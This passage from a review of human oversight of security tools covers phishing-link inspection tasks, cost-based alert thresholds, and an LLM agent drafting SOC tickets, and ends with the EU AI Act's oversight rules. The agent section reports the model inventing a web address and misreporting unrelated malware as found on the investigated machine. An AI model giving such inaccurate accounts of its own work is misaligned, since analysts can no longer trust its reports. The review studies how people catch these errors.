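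| | Opened phishing links | Opened genuine links |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 74.5% | 90.6% |
| Confirm the address | 57.2% | 87.9% |
| Drag the pieces into place | 61.0% | 89.4% |
| Inspection task | 35.0% | 82.1% |

Dragging pieces around did no better than a simple confirmation. The inspection tasks worked much better, probably because a wrong answer could reveal a misunderstanding. When people failed a highlighting or typing task on a phishing link, their most common mistake was to give the real company's domain. This revealed where they thought the link went, so the system could show them that it went somewhere else.

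Typing worked especially well against misspelt domains such as "paypai", because people typed the correct name without noticing the misspelling. After the typing task, 17.1% of people opened such links, compared with 79.2% of those who faced no obstacle. The tasks helped less with invented domains that began with a familiar name, such as "example-login.com". People can copy that domain correctly without knowing that the company doesn't own it.

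People given an inspection task were better at telling phishing links from genuine ones, not just more cautious. If we calculate d' for genuine and phishing links instead of right and wrong advice, it is about 0.66 without an obstacle and 1.30 with an inspection task. But people with the task also opened fewer genuine links (82.1%, compared with 90.6% without an obstacle). Lain and colleagues say this difference wasn't statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with their figures. Even if we count each person's seven genuine links as a single observation, a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance in groups of this size.

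In an ordinary inbox, where phishing is rare, the tasks would leave many more genuine links unopened for each phishing visit they prevented. Three in ten links in the experiment were phishing. Suppose an office receives 1,000 links, ten of them phishing, and people react as they did in the experiment. The tasks would prevent about four visits to phishing sites, but people would leave about 84 more genuine links unopened. At a median of six to ten seconds each, the tasks would take two or three hours. Lain and colleagues sensibly recommend using the tasks sporadically and where security matters most.

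Inspection tasks could still work well alongside an automated warning. A filter could prompt people to identify the domain only when it detects something suspicious, so that they check the evidence before seeing its verdict. Participants in this experiment weren't shown a verdict, though, so we don't know whether the tasks would help people overrule a filter that was wrong.

### Confidence scores that account for the stakes

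Showing people how likely the tool is to be wrong can also help them decide when to check. Accurate confidence labels helped people in Fregosi and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment, but even with an accurate score, an analyst must still decide whether to escalate an alert that is, say, 12% likely to be an attack.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose displaying a recommendation based on the cost of each mistake. An analyst should escalate an alert if its probability of being an attack is at least

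cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If missing an attack is ten times as bad as investigating a harmless alert, an analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being an attack, so she should escalate one with a 12% chance.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea on a public set of network traffic records. These are the results for one of their two detection models, a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

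| Rule | Attacks missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate at 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Escalate at 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Correct the scores, then escalate at 9% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

No people took part in the evaluation that produced this large reduction in cost. Each row of the table assumes that an analyst follows the rule exactly, so the table shows what happens when a computer applies a lower threshold and counts each missed attack ten times. It doesn't show that analysts would make better decisions with the new display. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a 40-participant study that could test this, but they leave it for future work.

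Their proposal also includes a safety rule to escalate any alert with "high" uncertainty, which they define as a corrected probability between 45% and 55%. With a threshold of 9%, analysts would already escalate all of those alerts, so the rule did not change the results.

The basic idea is still sensible, because a display that reads "12% likely to be an attack; escalate above 9%" shows an analyst why an unlikely threat is worth her time, which a probability alone doesn't. But it makes her decision depend heavily on the accuracy of the score. If the tool gives a new kind of attack a probability of only 2%, the display will recommend closing the alert, and the calculation behind the threshold will make that advice look well founded.

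### Screenshots in a working SOC

Banstola and colleagues tried to make checks easier in a real SOC at a large university, where most of the analysts were students. Two researchers worked there as analysts for about 14 months and built the Companion, a language-model agent that investigated alerts. It looked up whether an outside address had a bad reputation, which machine had contacted that address and who owned the machine. It then drafted the report that an analyst files when closing a ticket, the record of an alert and its investigation. The Companion could read the SOC's records but not change them.

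During the last four months, experienced analysts could use the Companion if they wanted to. Six of them used it on the 108 tickets that Banstola and colleagues examined.

At first, the drafts described each lookup's results in words. These descriptions were accurate, but analysts were reluctant to accept them, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. That was reasonable, because a language model can write a convincing account of a lookup it never made. In late May 2026, the researchers added screenshots of the pages the Companion had consulted. The language model could produce only text, so it couldn't have invented the images. Analysts could then glance at a screenshot to confirm what a reputation service had reported.

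The Companion handled almost none of the SOC's tickets in its first four weeks and 47.9% of them in the last four. Analysts also reused more of its writing. The median similarity between the Companion's draft and the final report rose from 50.0% before the screenshots to 96.7% afterwards. A score of 50% means little reuse, because even a report written from scratch contains the same addresses and alert names.

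The comparison of reuse is only suggestive because it includes just three tickets from before the change. Other things also changed. Analysts could write their own instructions for the Companion, and median similarity was 98.2% when they did, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. Analysts had also already been attaching screenshots to their own reports, so the new feature saved them paperwork. That could have made the Companion more popular even if nobody looked at the pictures closely.

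Analysts were more willing to keep the Companion's evidence than its conclusions.

| Part of the draft kept in the final report | Tickets (of 108) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 | 91% |
| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommendation | 74 | 69% |

On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the Companion's expression of uncertainty. Some of these edits probably reflected local knowledge. The Companion called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same service, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Using such a service can look suspicious in a log, but it is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices.

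### Why the SOC figures can't settle over-reliance

Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. The analysts didn't copy everything. They added their own screenshots to 51 tickets, and one analyst caught an invented web address by asking the Companion where the address had come from.

But nobody independently established which of the Companion's verdicts were right. Suppose each verdict was simply right or wrong, and 10 of the 108 were wrong. The over-reliance rate would be zero if all 10 were among the 36 verdicts that analysts changed, and 100% if all 10 were among the 72 they kept. The published figures would be the same either way. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts can't judge accuracy independently, because the Companion's reasoning influenced them.

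The direction of the changes is also hard to interpret. Analysts made the Companion's verdict more serious on only two tickets, and they never added an action that it hadn't recommended. In all seven cases of outright conflict, the Companion had called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the Companion and the other six judgement calls. The analysts may well have been right, but the same pattern would have appeared if they were too ready to dismiss alerts.

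The clear error shows that a screenshot can't verify that evidence came from the machine under investigation. The alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background information. The Companion looked it up and wrote its report as though it had found the malware on that machine. A screenshot of the lookup would have been genuine but irrelevant. The analyst rejected the verdict, but only someone who checked whether the evidence was connected to the machine could have known to do so.

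Analysts rarely questioned the Companion directly. They sent a follow-up message on 17 tickets, and on six tickets they asked for more evidence. This could mean that the drafts already contained what the analysts needed, or that the analysts had stopped looking for problems. Towards the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets. If these analysts didn't see the drafts, their verdicts could be compared with those of both the Companion and its users. The study would need many more tickets, though, because if the Companion were wrong 5% of the time, 108 tickets would contain only five or six wrong verdicts. A quicker test would give analysts old alerts with known outcomes, along with drafts that are sometimes wrong. Half the analysts would get text with screenshots, and the others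 text alone. This would show whether easier checks help people catch mistakes or only make them more comfortable accepting the draft.

### What EU law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, addresses over-reliance. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement compared with the remedies above, since an analyst can be aware of the bias and still have no quick way to check an alert.

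Most security tools probably won't have to meet even this requirement. The Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A security product could still be high-risk for other reasons, for instance if an employer used it to evaluate how staff behave. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028.
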